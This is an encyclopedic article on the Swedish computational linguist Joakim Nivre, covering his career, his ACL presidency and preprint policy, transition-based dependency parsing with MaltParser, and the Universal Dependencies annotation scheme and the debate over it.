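# Joakim Nivre: his career, his work on dependency parsing and Universal Dependencies, and his views on language models

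## Education, posts and service to the field

Joakim Nivre (born 1962) is a Swedish computational linguist, professor at Uppsala University and senior researcher at RISE (Research Institutes of Sweden). Computational linguists use computers to study human language, both to build tools such as translation programs and to learn how language works. Nivre is best known for helping to create transition-based dependency parsing in the early 2000s, a method that lets a computer work out the grammar of a sentence fast enough to process large amounts of text. He is also known for co-founding Universal Dependencies in 2014, an open project that describes the grammar of many languages in a single scheme. In 2017 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society.

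### Basic terms

Most of this work concerns the structure of sentences. In "Lisa ate pizza", the verb "ate" governs its subject, "Lisa", and its object, "pizza". In each link between two words, the governing word is the head and the governed word is the dependent. The links, labelled with relations such as subject and object, form a dependency tree, in which every word except one has a head.

| Word | Head | Label |
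|---|---|---|
| Lisa | ate | subject |
| ate | none | root |
| pizza | ate | object |

A parser is a program that assigns such an analysis to a sentence. This is difficult because the same sequence of word types can have different structures. Nivre gives the example of Lisa eating pizza with mushrooms and Lisa eating pizza with a fork in his 2023 lecture *Naturliga språk och artificiell intelligens* (Natural languages and artificial intelligence). "Mushrooms" depends on "pizza" because the mushrooms are part of the pizza, while "fork" depends on "ate" because the fork is used for eating. The parser has to choose among the possible trees, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sentence.

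Parsers of the kind Nivre builds learn from a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have annotated with grammatical analyses. Researchers test the parser on sentences that were not in its training data and compute its labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that receive both the right head and the right label. In the table above, a parser that attached "pizza" to "ate" but labelled it a subject would get two of the three words right, a score of 67%.

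Morphosyntax means word forms and sentence structure taken together. English shows that Lisa is the eater by putting her name before the verb, while many other languages use an ending on the noun. A language model is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text or a missing one. After "Lisa ate", for example, it should give "pizza" a higher probability than "Tuesday". It can learn this from plain text, whereas building a treebank takes expert labour.

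### Gothenburg: syntax, meaning and conversation

*Joakim Nivre's Publications* lists a 1984 bachelor's thesis on the position of adverbials in French sentences and a 1986 master's thesis on complements that become separated from their noun, both at the University of Gothenburg. It also lists a second bachelor's thesis, from 1987, on the semantics of verbs such as "believe", "know" and "regret", which report a person's attitude to a claim.

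Nivre's doctoral thesis in linguistics, *Situations, Meaning and Communication* (1992), used situation semantics, a framework that the logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry had developed in the early 1980s. Formal semanticists had commonly analysed a sentence's meaning in terms of the possible worlds in which it would be true, each complete in every detail. Barwise and Perry instead used situations, limited parts of the world that leave some facts about it unspecified. They treated a sentence's meaning as a relation between the situation in which someone utters it and the situation it describes, so "I am hungry" has one meaning but describes a different situation for each speaker. Nivre applied the approach to communication as well as to language, and in a 1994 paper he used it to analyse meaning as communicative intention.

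The theory's emphasis on the setting of an utterance leads easily to the study of conversation, which Nivre was already working on with the Gothenburg linguists Jens Allwood and Elisabeth Ahlsén. Their 1990 article on "speech management" covered features of speech that writing leaves out, such as the hesitations and self-corrections speakers use to plan and repair what they say. A second article, in 1992, covered linguistic feedback, the signals like "mm" and "yes" that listeners use to show attention, understanding or agreement. Later in the decade, the three wrote coding manuals for these phenomena, and Nivre drew up a standard for transcribing recorded speech.

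### The turn to statistics

In *Featured Linguist*, a short memoir for the mailing list LINGUIST List, Nivre (2020) describes his change of direction as more or less an accident. Around 1995 his department needed a course on statistical methods in computational linguistics and had nobody qualified to teach it. He volunteered, and learned the subject from Eugene Charniak's textbook *Statistical Language Learning* and a compendium with "Don't Panic!" on its cover. Other universities also lacked a qualified teacher, and he became what he calls an itinerant lecturer. The course list in his *Curriculum Vitae* includes courses in Antwerp (1998), Stockholm (2000) and Bergen (2002).

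The statistical methods he was teaching were then displacing grammatical rules written by hand, which gave deep analyses but often failed on ordinary text. Statistical systems used frequency counts from large text collections, and their analyses were shallower but covered more text. Nivre first used these methods in research on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In 1996 he and several colleagues used statistics from written language to tag spoken Swedish, which he had worked on before. He writes in the memoir that he found this more fun than formal semantics, and that situation semantics has since "faded into oblivion".

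His publications fit that account, though the conversion took years. The situation-theoretic paper appeared in 1994 and the first tagging paper in 1996, but he was still publishing on Swedish indefinite determiners in 2002.

Nivre continued to believe that grammatical structure mattered, but in the 1990s he changed his mind about where a program should get its grammar. Earlier systems had relied on rules written by linguists, and he came to think that programs should learn from examples annotated by linguists. In the 2023 lecture he explains why he spent so long teaching computers to parse. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, linguists had seen syntax as the source of the human ability to produce and understand sentences never heard before, so it seemed reasonable to assume that a machine with human-level language would need to analyse syntax too. He adds that ten years earlier most researchers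 would have wanted separate modules for word structure and syntax in any language system, and that the need for them is now far from obvious.

Nivre has given popular lectures on computers and language understanding (for a 2015 yearbook), the path "from greedy algorithms to universal grammar" (for a 2019 yearbook), and artificial intelligence (in 2023).

### Växjö and Uppsala

In 2000, Nivre moved to Växjö University, a small, young institution in southern Sweden, as a senior lecturer in computer science. He wanted to strengthen his computing skills. The university had less research money than Gothenburg but plenty of pioneer spirit, he recalls. He took a master's degree in computer science in 2001, became professor of computational linguistics in 2002 and completed a second doctorate, in computer science, in 2005.

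Nivre's second thesis was *Inductive Dependency Parsing of Natural Language Text*. The parsing is "inductive" because the parser learns from the examples in a treebank. He turned the thesis into a book in 2006, and his group implemented the approach in the program MaltParser. Nivre says that he stumbled on the topic. Dependency parsing was such a niche in 2003 that he spent almost half of his first conference talk on it explaining what it was and why anyone should care. He attributes his later standing partly to timing, because he was one of the first to apply the new statistical methods to the problem. He shares the credit with colleagues such as Yuji Matsumoto and Ryan McDonald, who were working along similar lines.

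Nivre became a visiting professor at Uppsala University in 2005 and took up its chair of computational linguistics in 2008, a year before he left his chair in Växjö. In July 2010 he and his colleagues hosted the ACL's annual conference in Uppsala. Almost 1,000 people came, which seemed huge at the time, but the 2019 meeting in Florence drew more than 3,000.

In 2012 Nivre was a visiting scientist at Google in New York. He went there to help the company improve its language analysis, according to Uppsala University's *Language is difficult for Google's computers* (2014). By his account, Google adopted transition-based parsing in its translation system and search engine at about that time. He was head of department for a year, vice-dean for another, and then dean of Uppsala's Faculty of Languages in 2021–2022. In 2021 he joined RISE, where his research has centred on language models.

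Nivre appears to still hold both posts in late 2026. His Uppsala chair is certain, since Uppsala University's *Computational Linguistics* page listed him as professor in 2026 and he used that title when signing a notice for a job starting in January 2026. The evidence for the RISE post is a little weaker. *Joakim Nivre's Home Page* still named both posts in 2026, but RISE's *Joakim Nivre* page carries figures from May 2023, and a June 2025 biography from CLASP, a research centre in Gothenburg, mentions only Uppsala.

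### The ACL presidency

Nivre was vice-president-elect of the ACL in 2015, vice-president in 2016, president in 2017 and past president in 2018. He gave his presidential address in Vancouver on 31 July 2017, at the opening of the annual conference. In the abstract, printed in the conference programme (ACL, 2017), he argued that the field had grown so quickly that some of its habits no longer suited it, and he identified three matters for attention.

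He said that the executive committee had begun to act on equity and diversity and that there was clearly more to do. He warned that the volume of submissions was straining the reviewing system. He also called for good science, with better methodology and research ethics, at a time when nobody could take the role of science in society for granted.

Policy changed soonest in publishing. ACL conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. By 2017 many authors were also posting preprints, usually under their own names, which put their papers online before review. A reviewer who comes across the preprint knows who wrote the paper.

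Nivre co-wrote *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) and brought the survey results to Vancouver. The report analysed 623 complete responses, equal to about 20% of ACL's membership. Of the respondents, 88% thought double-blind review was important, and 65% ranked it above the freedom to post preprints, while 9% ranked it below. Yet 86% read preprints at least sometimes, and 69% thought it highly probable that preprint servers would become a permanent part of the field.

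Any rule on preprints would also affect some groups more than others. A ban would have restricted the youngest researchers most, since 56% of graduate students posted preprints at least sometimes, compared with 36% of researchers in academia. Men were also more likely to post them than women (51% compared with 34%). But people who valued blind review cared most about its role in preventing unconscious bias, and women were less willing than men to let reviewers see authors' names.

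Foster and colleagues judged the sample representative as far as they could tell, but noted that people from well-known institutions seemed overrepresented. The largest group of respondents came from Europe, Africa and the Middle East, although the Americas had more ACL members. These imbalances could shift the figures by some percentage points but are unlikely to overturn a majority of 65% to 9%.

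A working group then drafted new rules, drawing on the survey and on discussion at the Vancouver business meeting, according to ACL's *New Policies for Submission, Review and Citation*. A notice from the association's journal, TACL (2017), announced them on 27 October 2017, and they took effect for submissions from January 2018. The main rule set an anonymity period, from one month before the submission deadline until the decision, during which authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names. They could post one before it began if they declared it and did not publicise it further during the period, and they could post an anonymous version at any time.

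The rules were a compromise that restricted preprints around each deadline and allowed them for the rest of the year. In the survey, 240 people had chosen a ban on preprints before acceptance, and 147 of them had chosen no other option.

The citation rules addressed another problem from the survey. 14% of reviewers admitted marking a paper down for not citing a very relevant preprint, and 20% for not comparing its results with one. Under the policy ACL maintains, refereed publications take priority over preprints. Authors need not make detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the deadline, but they should still cite and discuss it where feasible. Reviewers should point out a missing preprint without penalising the authors for it.

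The anonymity period was in force for six years. Since early 2024, authors have been free to post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time, according to ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system. Reviewers still see anonymous papers, and the system gives priority to reviews from people who do not know the authors. The citation rules of 2017 remain in the policy.

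The overload that Nivre described in Vancouver has since led to stricter rules. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review caps submissions at the number its reviewers can handle and guarantees a review only for papers submitted with a qualified person willing to help with reviewing. It also limits each author to 20 papers, with at most five as first author.

### Honours

Nivre has been a Fellow of the ACL since 2021. In 2023 he received the association's Dragomir Radev Distinguished Service Award, and he and his co-authors received a Test-of-Time Award for a paper that led up to Universal Dependencies. ACL (2023) gave the service award for the offices he had held in the association and the more than twenty conferences and workshops he had chaired or organised. It singled out his work on local arrangements for the 2010 conference, which it described as one of the most demanding jobs in the community.

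The ACL citation and Nivre's own record differ on two points. The citation lists him as both general chair and local arrangements chair of the 2010 conference, but Nivre lists only the local arrangements role, as does his older ACL Wiki user page, *User:JoakimNivre*. The citation also lists him as treasurer of the Northern European Association for Language Technology from 2006 "until today" (2023), but his curriculum vitae ends the term in 2011. Nivre's own record is probably more reliable about the posts he held.

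The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) gave Nivre the Chester Carlson Research Award, worth 100,000 Swedish kronor, in October 2024 or later. IVA's announcement, *Joakim Nivre granted the Chester Carlson Research Award*, is undated but gives his citation count as of October 2024, more than 25,000. The academy praised him for new ideas in computational linguistics, for leading other researchers and for working with them to advance language technology. It also pointed to practical uses of his work, such as machine translation.

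The academy's president, Sylvia Schwaag Serger, went further and said that his research on grammatical analysis had contributed to the development of language models. Nivre's own account in the 2023 lecture gives that claim little support. He stresses that large language models learn from plain text, without the annotated sentences his parsers depend on. He sees treebanks instead as a way to test what the finished models have learned about grammar.

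## Transition-based parsing and MaltParser

A parser has to find one tree among a very large number. A dependency tree is projective if each word, together with all the words that depend on it directly or indirectly, forms an unbroken stretch of the sentence. Most sentences have projective trees. Even if we count only projective trees and ignore their labels, a five-word sentence has 143 possible trees and a ten-word sentence has 690,690. Trying them all would be far too slow.

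Most parsers around 2000 derived every analysis of a sentence that a formal grammar allowed, then ranked the results with a probability model. Nivre recalls in his lecture on natural languages and artificial intelligence (given in October 2022 and published in 2023) that this could take several seconds per sentence. The parsers were also brittle, because misspellings, missing words and newly coined words often fell outside the grammar. And the method differed from human reading, since psycholinguistic studies had found that people normally go straight to one analysis and notice an ambiguity only when something goes wrong.

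### Four requirements and two ideas

Nivre set four requirements for a parser. It should give every sentence at least one analysis, at most one analysis, and the correct analysis, and it should do so in linear time. Linear time means that a 20-word sentence takes twice as long to parse as a 10-word one.

He met these requirements with two ideas. The first was to use a greedy parser, which takes the best-looking action at each step and never goes back, so it quickly produces exactly one analysis. The second was to learn from a treebank which action to choose, so that the analysis would be correct as often as possible, though correctness is the only one of the four requirements that the design cannot guarantee.

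In *Algorithms for Deterministic Incremental Dependency Parsing* (2008), Nivre credits Taku Kudo and Yuji Matsumoto with pioneering this combination in 2002, for Japanese. Hiroyasu Yamada and Matsumoto extended it to English in 2003. Nivre published his own algorithm the same year, but with handwritten rules. He added machine learning in 2004 with his students Johan Hall and Jens Nilsson.

### Building a tree step by step

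A transition system is a small set of actions that build a dependency tree step by step. The words that the parser has not yet reached wait in a buffer. The words it is still working on sit in a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. The arc-standard system has three actions:

- Shift moves the next word from the buffer to the top of the stack.
- Left-Arc makes the top word the head of the word below it and removes the lower word.
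- Right-Arc makes the lower word the head of the top word and removes the top word.

In both linking actions, the parser also chooses a label for the link. A word that leaves the stack has its head and cannot receive more dependents, so all its dependents must be attached by then.

In Swedish, Nivre's two pizza sentences are "Lisa åt pizza med svamp" (with mushrooms) and "Lisa åt pizza med gaffel" (with a fork). In his trees, the preposition "med" depends on the noun that follows it, with the label "case". The table shows the actions for both sentences, with the top of the stack on the right.

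| Step | Mushrooms: action | Stack | Fork: action | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | Lisa | Shift | Lisa |
| 2 | Shift | Lisa, åt | Shift | Lisa, åt |
| 3 | Left-Arc (subject) | åt | Left-Arc (subject) | åt |
| 4 | Shift | åt, pizza | Shift | åt, pizza |
| 5 | Shift | åt, pizza, med | Right-Arc (object) | åt |
| 6 | Shift | åt, pizza, med, svamp | Shift | åt, med |
| 7 | Left-Arc (case) | åt, pizza, svamp | Shift | åt, med, gaffel |
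| 8 | Right-Arc (noun modifier) | åt, pizza | Left-Arc (case) | åt, gaffel |
| 9 | Right-Arc (object) | åt | Right-Arc (verb modifier) | åt |

The parser takes nine actions for each sentence, and the two sequences first differ at step 5, when "med" is still the next word in the buffer. The parser has to keep "pizza" on the stack to make it the head of "svamp", but has to remove it to make "gaffel" a dependent of "åt", because "pizza" would otherwise be between those two words.

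The arc-eager system, which Nivre introduced in 2003, postpones this choice. Its linking actions join the top of the stack to the next word in the buffer. Left-Arc still removes the dependent, but Right-Arc puts the dependent on the stack, where it can receive dependents of its own. A fourth action, Reduce, removes the top word from the stack once it has a head.

| Step | Mushrooms: action | Stack | Fork: action | Stack |
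|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | Lisa | Shift | Lisa |
| 2 | Left-Arc (subject) | empty | Left-Arc (subject) | empty |
| 3 | Shift | åt | Shift | åt |
| 4 | Right-Arc (object) | åt, pizza | Right-Arc (object) | åt, pizza |
| 5 | Shift | åt, pizza, med | Shift | åt, pizza, med |
| 6 | Left-Arc (case) | åt, pizza | Left-Arc (case) | åt, pizza |
| 7 | Right-Arc (noun modifier) | åt, pizza, svamp | Reduce | åt |
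| 8 | | | Right-Arc (verb modifier) | åt, gaffel |

The parser makes "pizza" the object at step 4 in both sentences, and the sequences of actions do not differ until step 7, when the next word is the noun itself. The mushroom sentence takes seven actions and the fork sentence eight.

### Learning the actions from a treebank

To train the parser, a program runs the transition system over the sentences in a treebank and uses each annotated tree to pick the correct actions. At every step it records the stack, the buffer and the action. The mushroom sentence yields nine training examples for an arc-standard parser. At step 5 the correct action is Shift for the mushroom sentence and Right-Arc for the fork sentence, and the two states differ only in the noun after "med".

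A classifier learns from such examples to predict the next action, using features of the current state such as the word forms, their parts of speech and the labels of existing links. In Nivre's 2008 experiments, the features also covered the next four words in the buffer, which gave even an arc-standard parser some information about the noun when selecting an action.

*A generic architecture for data-driven dependency parsing* (Hall and Nivre, 2006) describes how MaltParser keeps the parsing algorithm, the features and the learning method in separate modules. Users can change one without changing the others, and if they have a treebank for a new language, they can train a parser for it without writing a grammar.

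### How fast it is

Parsing time grows linearly with sentence length in both the arc-standard and arc-eager systems. An arc-standard parser takes *n* Shifts for a sentence of *n* words, one for each word, and adds *n* − 1 links, because every word except one gets a head. That makes 2*n* − 1 actions, or nine for five words. An arc-eager parser needs at most 2*n* actions, since each word enters the stack once and leaves it at most once. The time for each prediction depends on the classifier and not on the length of the sentence.

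In the lecture, Nivre says that the resulting system matched the accuracy of the best earlier ones and was thousands of times faster. His published timings do not support a speedup that large. In the 2008 article, an arc-eager parser took 201 seconds to parse a Swedish test set of about 5,000 words, or roughly 0.7 seconds for a sentence of average length. The Czech test set took 3,460 seconds, about 12 seconds per sentence, which is no faster than the "several seconds" he attributes to the older parsers. The Japanese test set, with short sentences and few labels, took 9 seconds in all.

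The classifiers caused most of this delay. They were support vector machines, which compare each new case with selected training examples, so they slow down as the treebank grows. The Czech treebank had 1.2 million words and the Swedish one 191,000. A simpler classifier would have been much faster, so the claim may well hold for other versions of the parser. However, the article did not time a grammar-based parser on the same sentences, and linear time describes only how parsing time grows with sentence length.

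Nivre also gives no source in the lecture for his statement that Google used the method in its search engine and translation system. Google clearly worked with the approach, since it released a transition-based parser, SyntaxNet, as free software in 2016. The claim about the two products depends on Nivre's own statement, though he was in a good position to know because he was a visiting scientist at Google in 2012.

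### Early mistakes

A greedy parser cannot undo a wrong action, and one mistake can lead to others. Suppose an arc-standard parser parses "Lisa ate pizza with mushrooms that Nils had baked", meaning that Nils baked the pizza. If it links "pizza" to "ate" too soon, "pizza" leaves the stack, so "mushrooms" and "baked" both get the wrong head. The mistake also produces a state that never arose in training, because all training examples came from correct sequences.

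Yoav Goldberg and Nivre addressed this weakness in *Training deterministic parsers with non-deterministic oracles* (2013). An oracle is the procedure that supplies the correct action during training. The older, static oracle provides a single correct sequence of actions for each sentence and cannot guide the parser once it has left that sequence. A dynamic oracle works from any state and identifies the actions that still lead to the best reachable tree. The parser can therefore follow some of its own wrong predictions during training and learn to limit the further errors they cause.

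Other researchers made the parser less greedy. With beam search, it keeps several partial analyses at once and picks the best at the end, but it runs more slowly.

### Trees with interrupted phrases

Neither arc-standard nor arc-eager parsing can build a non-projective tree. In "A pizza arrived with mushrooms", the link between "pizza" and "with mushrooms" is non-projective because "arrived" interrupts the phrase. In the treebanks that Nivre used in 2008, such links made up only 5.4% of the links in Dutch but occurred in 36% of the sentences. For Swedish the figures were 1% and 10%, and the Chinese treebank had none.

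Nivre and Nilsson's first solution, pseudo-projective parsing (2005), changes the trees instead of the parser. Before training, a program makes the tree projective by moving "mushrooms" up from "pizza" to "arrived". It also adds a note to the label of "mushrooms" to record that its true head is a subject. The parser learns these extended labels. After parsing, another program uses the note to find the subject of "arrived" and moves "mushrooms" back down to it.

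In the 2008 experiments, this raised the labelled attachment score of the arc-eager parser for Dutch from 74.8% to 76.9%. The gains came mainly in languages where more than 1% of links were non-projective. For Swedish, the score fell from 82.6% to 82.4%, and parsing time nearly doubled because the extra labels made each prediction harder.

In 2009 Nivre instead added an action called Swap to the arc-standard system. Swap moves the second word on the stack back to the buffer, changing the word order. When the stack holds "pizza", "arrived" and "mushrooms", Swap moves "arrived" back to the buffer. The parser can then link "mushrooms" to "pizza" and return "arrived" to the stack with another Shift. With Swap, the parser can produce any non-projective tree. Parsing time grows with the square of the sentence length in the worst case, because words can move back many times, but in real treebanks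 so few words needed to move that it grew linearly. In tests on five languages, the parser achieved state-of-the-art accuracy, with especially good results for the share of sentences it got entirely right.

### Results across languages

Nivre first tested the parser in *An Efficient Algorithm for Projective Dependency Parsing* (2003), using 126 handwritten rules about which kinds of word can govern which others. The test set was small, with 257 Swedish sentences, or about 4,000 words, which he had annotated himself. With a fixed order of priority among the actions, the parser found the right head for 80.0% of words. A better rule for choosing between Shift and Reduce raised this to 87.8%, and some lookahead after verbs raised it to 89.0%. The parser did not assign labels, and it received the correct part of speech for every word. Nivre expected to lose about three points with automatic tagging,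 and cautiously concluded that more than 85% was achievable.

A much harder test came in 2006 with a shared task, a competition in which research groups train their systems on the same data. The organisers of the CoNLL conference supplied treebanks for 13 languages, 12 of which counted towards the ranking, each with about 5,000 test words. Of the 19 groups, Ryan McDonald's came first with an average labelled attachment score of 80.3%, and Nivre's came second with 80.2%. McDonald's system, MSTParser, used the rival graph-based method. The two systems' scores differed more on individual languages.

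| Language | MaltParser | MSTParser |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| German | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Swedish | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| Czech | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Slovene | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Turkish | 65.7% | 63.2% |

The differences between languages partly reflect the treebanks. The Japanese treebank contained short dialogues about business appointments, and the Slovene one had only 29,000 words of training data. The treebanks also followed different annotation schemes, so the scores do not show which languages are hardest to parse.

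In 2007 the task covered ten languages and attracted 23 systems. *Single Malt or Blended* (Hall, Nilsson and colleagues, 2007) describes two entries built with MaltParser. The "single malt" entry, one parser tuned for each language, came fifth with 79.8%. The "blended" entry combined the output of several parsers and came first with 80.3%, though its 0.03-point lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. The blended entry beat the single parser in nine languages but did much worse in Chinese, with 75.8% against 83.5%.

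Nivre and seven colleagues concluded in *MaltParser* (2007) that the system was robust, efficient and accurate for a wide range of languages, without special adjustments and with fairly little training data. The shared task results support the claim that it worked for many languages. Its accuracy was high by the standards of the time, but with a score of 66% for Turkish, it gave about one word in three the wrong head or label.

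The choice between the two transition systems also mattered more for some languages than for others. In Nivre's 2008 comparison, arc-eager averaged 79.3% over 13 languages and arc-standard averaged 79.4%. With pseudo-projective parsing added, arc-standard scored higher than arc-eager in Czech (80.1% to 77.5%) but lower in Spanish (78.4% to 79.6%).

Nivre traced this to when the parsers link words to their heads. An arc-standard parser has to link a word to a head on its left at the right moment. If it acts too early, the word can't receive later dependents, and if it waits too long, the word never gets its head. An arc-eager parser avoids this problem but chooses links with less information. This reduces accuracy most for links near the root, which often span long distances, and the Czech treebank had many of these with several different labels. He considered the explanation provisional,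 pending a more detailed study of the errors.

### Comparison with graph-based parsing

A graph-based parser scores every possible link between two words and then searches for the tree with the highest score, which in the simplest version is the sum of the scores of its links. The search covers all possible trees, so an early mistake cannot affect the result. But to keep the search manageable, the parser must score each link mostly independently of the others. A transition-based parser can use everything it has built so far to choose its next action, but it considers only one sequence of actions.

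McDonald and Nivre (2007) found in *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models* that these differences showed up in the errors of their two parsers, although overall accuracy was similar. MaltParser was better at short links, where detailed local information helps, while MSTParser was better at long links and those near the root, which a greedy parser tends to reach after many chances to make mistakes.

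This suggested that each method could help improve the other. In a longer follow-up, *Analyzing and Integrating Dependency Parsers* (2011), McDonald and Nivre asked how to classify the different approaches, what errors each made and whether such an analysis could lead to better parsers. They improved both parsers by giving each one the other's output as additional features.

### The two books

Nivre's research monograph *Inductive Dependency Parsing* (2006) gives the fullest description of his arc-eager algorithm and explains how to combine it with features and machine learning. It reports experiments on Swedish and English.

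*Dependency Parsing* (2009), a textbook by Kübler, McDonald and Nivre, covers the whole field. It distinguishes data-driven methods from those that use a formal grammar, and divides the data-driven methods into transition-based and graph-based parsing, with a chapter on each. Other chapters cover evaluation and compare the methods. The organisers of the 2006 shared task had called the two data-driven approaches "stepwise" and "all-pairs". McDonald and Nivre introduced the present names in 2007, and the textbook presented them to students as the field's basic division.

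### Parsing with pretrained language models

Neural networks replaced support vector machines in the 2010s, but at first parsers remained weak on long dependencies. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2022) cite a 2017 study in which Miryam de Lhoneux, Sara Stymne and Nivre compared a neural and a classical parser that used the same transition-based algorithm. Both became less accurate as the distance between head and dependent grew.

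Pretrained language models changed this. They represent each word by a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence, so the numbers for "pizza" differ depending on whether "mushrooms" or "fork" follows. In 2019, Artur Kulmizev, Nivre and colleagues repeated the old comparison with such representations on 13 languages. Both kinds of parser improved, but the transition-based one gained more, and the two ended up with almost the same accuracy and errors. The researchers attributed this to the greedy parser now having information about the rest of the sentence at every step, which makes an early mistake less likely. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez also report that these representations offset the usual problems of transition-based parsing.

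Dedicated parsers in 2025–2026 generally use a pretrained model such as BERT or XLM-R that has been trained further on a treebank, as MaChAmp and Trankit do. Both score links with the graph-based method, which is now more common. Transition-based parsing is still in everyday use in spaCy, a popular text-processing library.

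## Universal Dependencies

The parser scores from the 2006 shared task were hard to compare across languages because almost every treebank had its own annotation scheme, based on a national grammatical tradition. A low score could mean that the language was hard to parse, or only that its annotators had made finer distinctions. In his 2023 lecture, Nivre names this difficulty in comparing scores as the main harm caused by the lack of a standard. Schemes differed even within one language, and in 2002 he published a comparison of four for Swedish.

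Jan Hajič, a computational linguist in Prague, illustrates the problem in his lecture slides *Universal Dependencies* (2017) with the sentence "My daughter bought some bread and cheese". It is "Min datter købte nogle brød og ost" in Danish and "Min dotter köpte några bröd och ost" in Swedish. The Danish and Swedish sentences match word for word, but the treebanks for the two languages analyze them differently. In the Danish treebank, "min" (my) is the subject of the verb and "datter" (daughter) depends on it. In the Swedish treebank, "dotter" is the subject and "min" depends on it. A parser that had learned the Danish scheme perfectly would lose points on every such phrase in Swedish.

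Universal Dependencies (UD) replaces these schemes with a single one.

### Origins and organisation

UD combines three older resources. Stanford researchers developed the first, Stanford Dependencies, in 2005 as a set of grammatical relations for English, to help programs judge whether one text follows from another. Google's universal part-of-speech tags, published in 2012, are a short list of word classes that can replace the tags of many treebanks. Google's tags grew out of McDonald and Nivre's 2007 study of parser errors, according to Universal Dependencies' *Introduction*. Interset, by Daniel Zeman in Prague, converts between systems for describing word forms.

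"Universal Dependency Annotation for Multilingual Parsing" (2013), by McDonald, Nivre and eleven colleagues, was the first attempt to combine the Stanford relations with Google's tags. They released treebanks in one scheme for six languages: English, French, German, Korean, Spanish and Swedish. They also used the treebanks to test parsers trained on one language and applied to another. Such tests had been unreliable because treebanks for different languages used different annotation schemes. The paper won the ACL's Test-of-Time Award in 2023.

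Other groups were working towards the same goal. Universal Dependencies' *History of the UD Project* credits Reut Tsarfaty with the first proposal for adding morphology, in 2013. HamleDT, a project in Prague, had converted treebanks for 30 languages to the Stanford and Google categories by 2014. The groups met in Gothenburg in April 2014 and merged their efforts. They published guidelines that October and the first ten treebanks in January 2015. The second version of the guidelines, published in December 2016, is still in use, with gradual improvements.

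The project publishes no formal list of founders, but *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) counts a dozen researchers at the start. The 2016 paper on the first version also has twelve authors: Nivre, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Filip Ginter, Yoav Goldberg, Jan Hajič, Christopher Manning, Ryan McDonald, Slav Petrov, Sampo Pyysalo, Natalia Silveira, Reut Tsarfaty and Daniel Zeman.

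Nivre coordinates the project, and its website also lists him as "chief cat herder". Ginter, Pyysalo and Zeman manage the releases, a core group of 17 people maintains the universal guidelines, and a separate team looks after each language. Members raise problems on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and settle them by discussion and voting. Nivre has also written or co-written papers on the UD treebanks for Swedish, Persian and Albanian.

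The project's introduction describes the scheme as a compromise between six aims. The scheme should give a sound analysis of each language, bring out parallels between languages, allow fast and consistent annotation, make sense to non-linguists, allow accurate parsing, and support later tasks such as translation. It is easy to improve the scheme on one of these aims, but hard to do so without making it worse on the others.

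### The annotation scheme

Annotators first divide the text into grammatical words, which do not always match written words. In "the army's", they treat the ending "'s" as a separate word because it can attach to a whole phrase, as in "the army of the undead's". They then add three kinds of information to each word.

The part-of-speech tag is one of 17 universal word classes, such as NOUN, VERB, DET (determiners, including articles) and ADP (prepositions and postpositions). A language does not have to use all of them.

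Morphological features are written as a name and a value, such as "Number=Plur" for a plural or "Case=Acc" for an accusative. In Swedish "husen" (the houses), the noun carries "Definite=Def" because its ending expresses definiteness, while in English the article "the" carries that feature. Teams can add features that only their language needs. The team for Wolof, a West African language, did this for auxiliaries that show which part of the sentence is in focus.

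The third layer is the dependency tree, which uses 37 universal relations. They include "nsubj" for a subject, "obj" for an object and "obl" for other nominals attached to a verb, such as a place or an instrument. The list is closed, but a team can add a subtype after a colon. For example, many languages use "acl:relcl" for a relative clause. Software that does not support the subtype can still use "acl", the relation for a clause that modifies a noun.

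De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues use the example "The dog chased the cat from the room", which has eight words in English and four in Finnish ("Koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta").

| English word | Class | Head | Relation | Finnish equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | DET | dog | det | none |
| dog | NOUN | chased | nsubj | koira (Case=Nom) |
| chased | VERB | none | root | jahtasi |
| the | DET | cat | det | none |
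| cat | NOUN | chased | obj | kissan (Case=Acc) |
| from | ADP | room | case | the ending "-sta" |
| the | DET | room | det | none |
| room | NOUN | chased | obl | huoneesta (Case=Ela) |

The four Finnish words have the same classes, heads and relations as "dog", "chased", "cat" and "room". The other four English words have no separate counterparts because Finnish has no articles and expresses "from" with the elative case. This case means "out of" and appears in the annotation as the feature "Case=Ela".

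Universal Dependencies uses the same labels for all languages, but the tests for applying them vary. English auxiliaries such as "can" and "must" form questions and negatives without "do", which sets them apart from main verbs. Other languages need other tests, which may separate auxiliaries from main verbs differently. De Marneffe and colleagues accept this and claim only that words with the same label behave partly alike across languages.

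### The dispute over function words

The match between English and Finnish depends on UD's rule that content words are heads and function words attach to them. Content words, such as "room" and "chase", have their own meaning, while function words, such as "from", "the" and "will", mainly mark grammar. Even in "The houses are new", the head is "new", and "are" attaches to it. Russian normally leaves out "are" in such sentences, so this choice gives English and Russian the same basic tree.

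Most work in dependency grammar does the opposite. In *The status of function words in dependency grammar*, Osborne and Gerdes (2019) argue that linguistic evidence does not support UD's choice. One standard kind of evidence is what speakers can leave out. In "The dog will chase the cat, and the wolf will too", the second clause omits "chase the cat" but keeps "will", which suggests that "chase the cat" is a unit governed by "will". This unit is a complete branch of the tree if "will" is the head, but not in UD, where "chase" also governs "the dog" and "will".

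In 2018, Kim Gerdes and three colleagues used this principle to build an alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). It treats auxiliaries and prepositions as heads but keeps articles as dependents of their nouns.

| Phrase | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| will chase | chase | will |
| from the room | room | from |
| are new | new | are |

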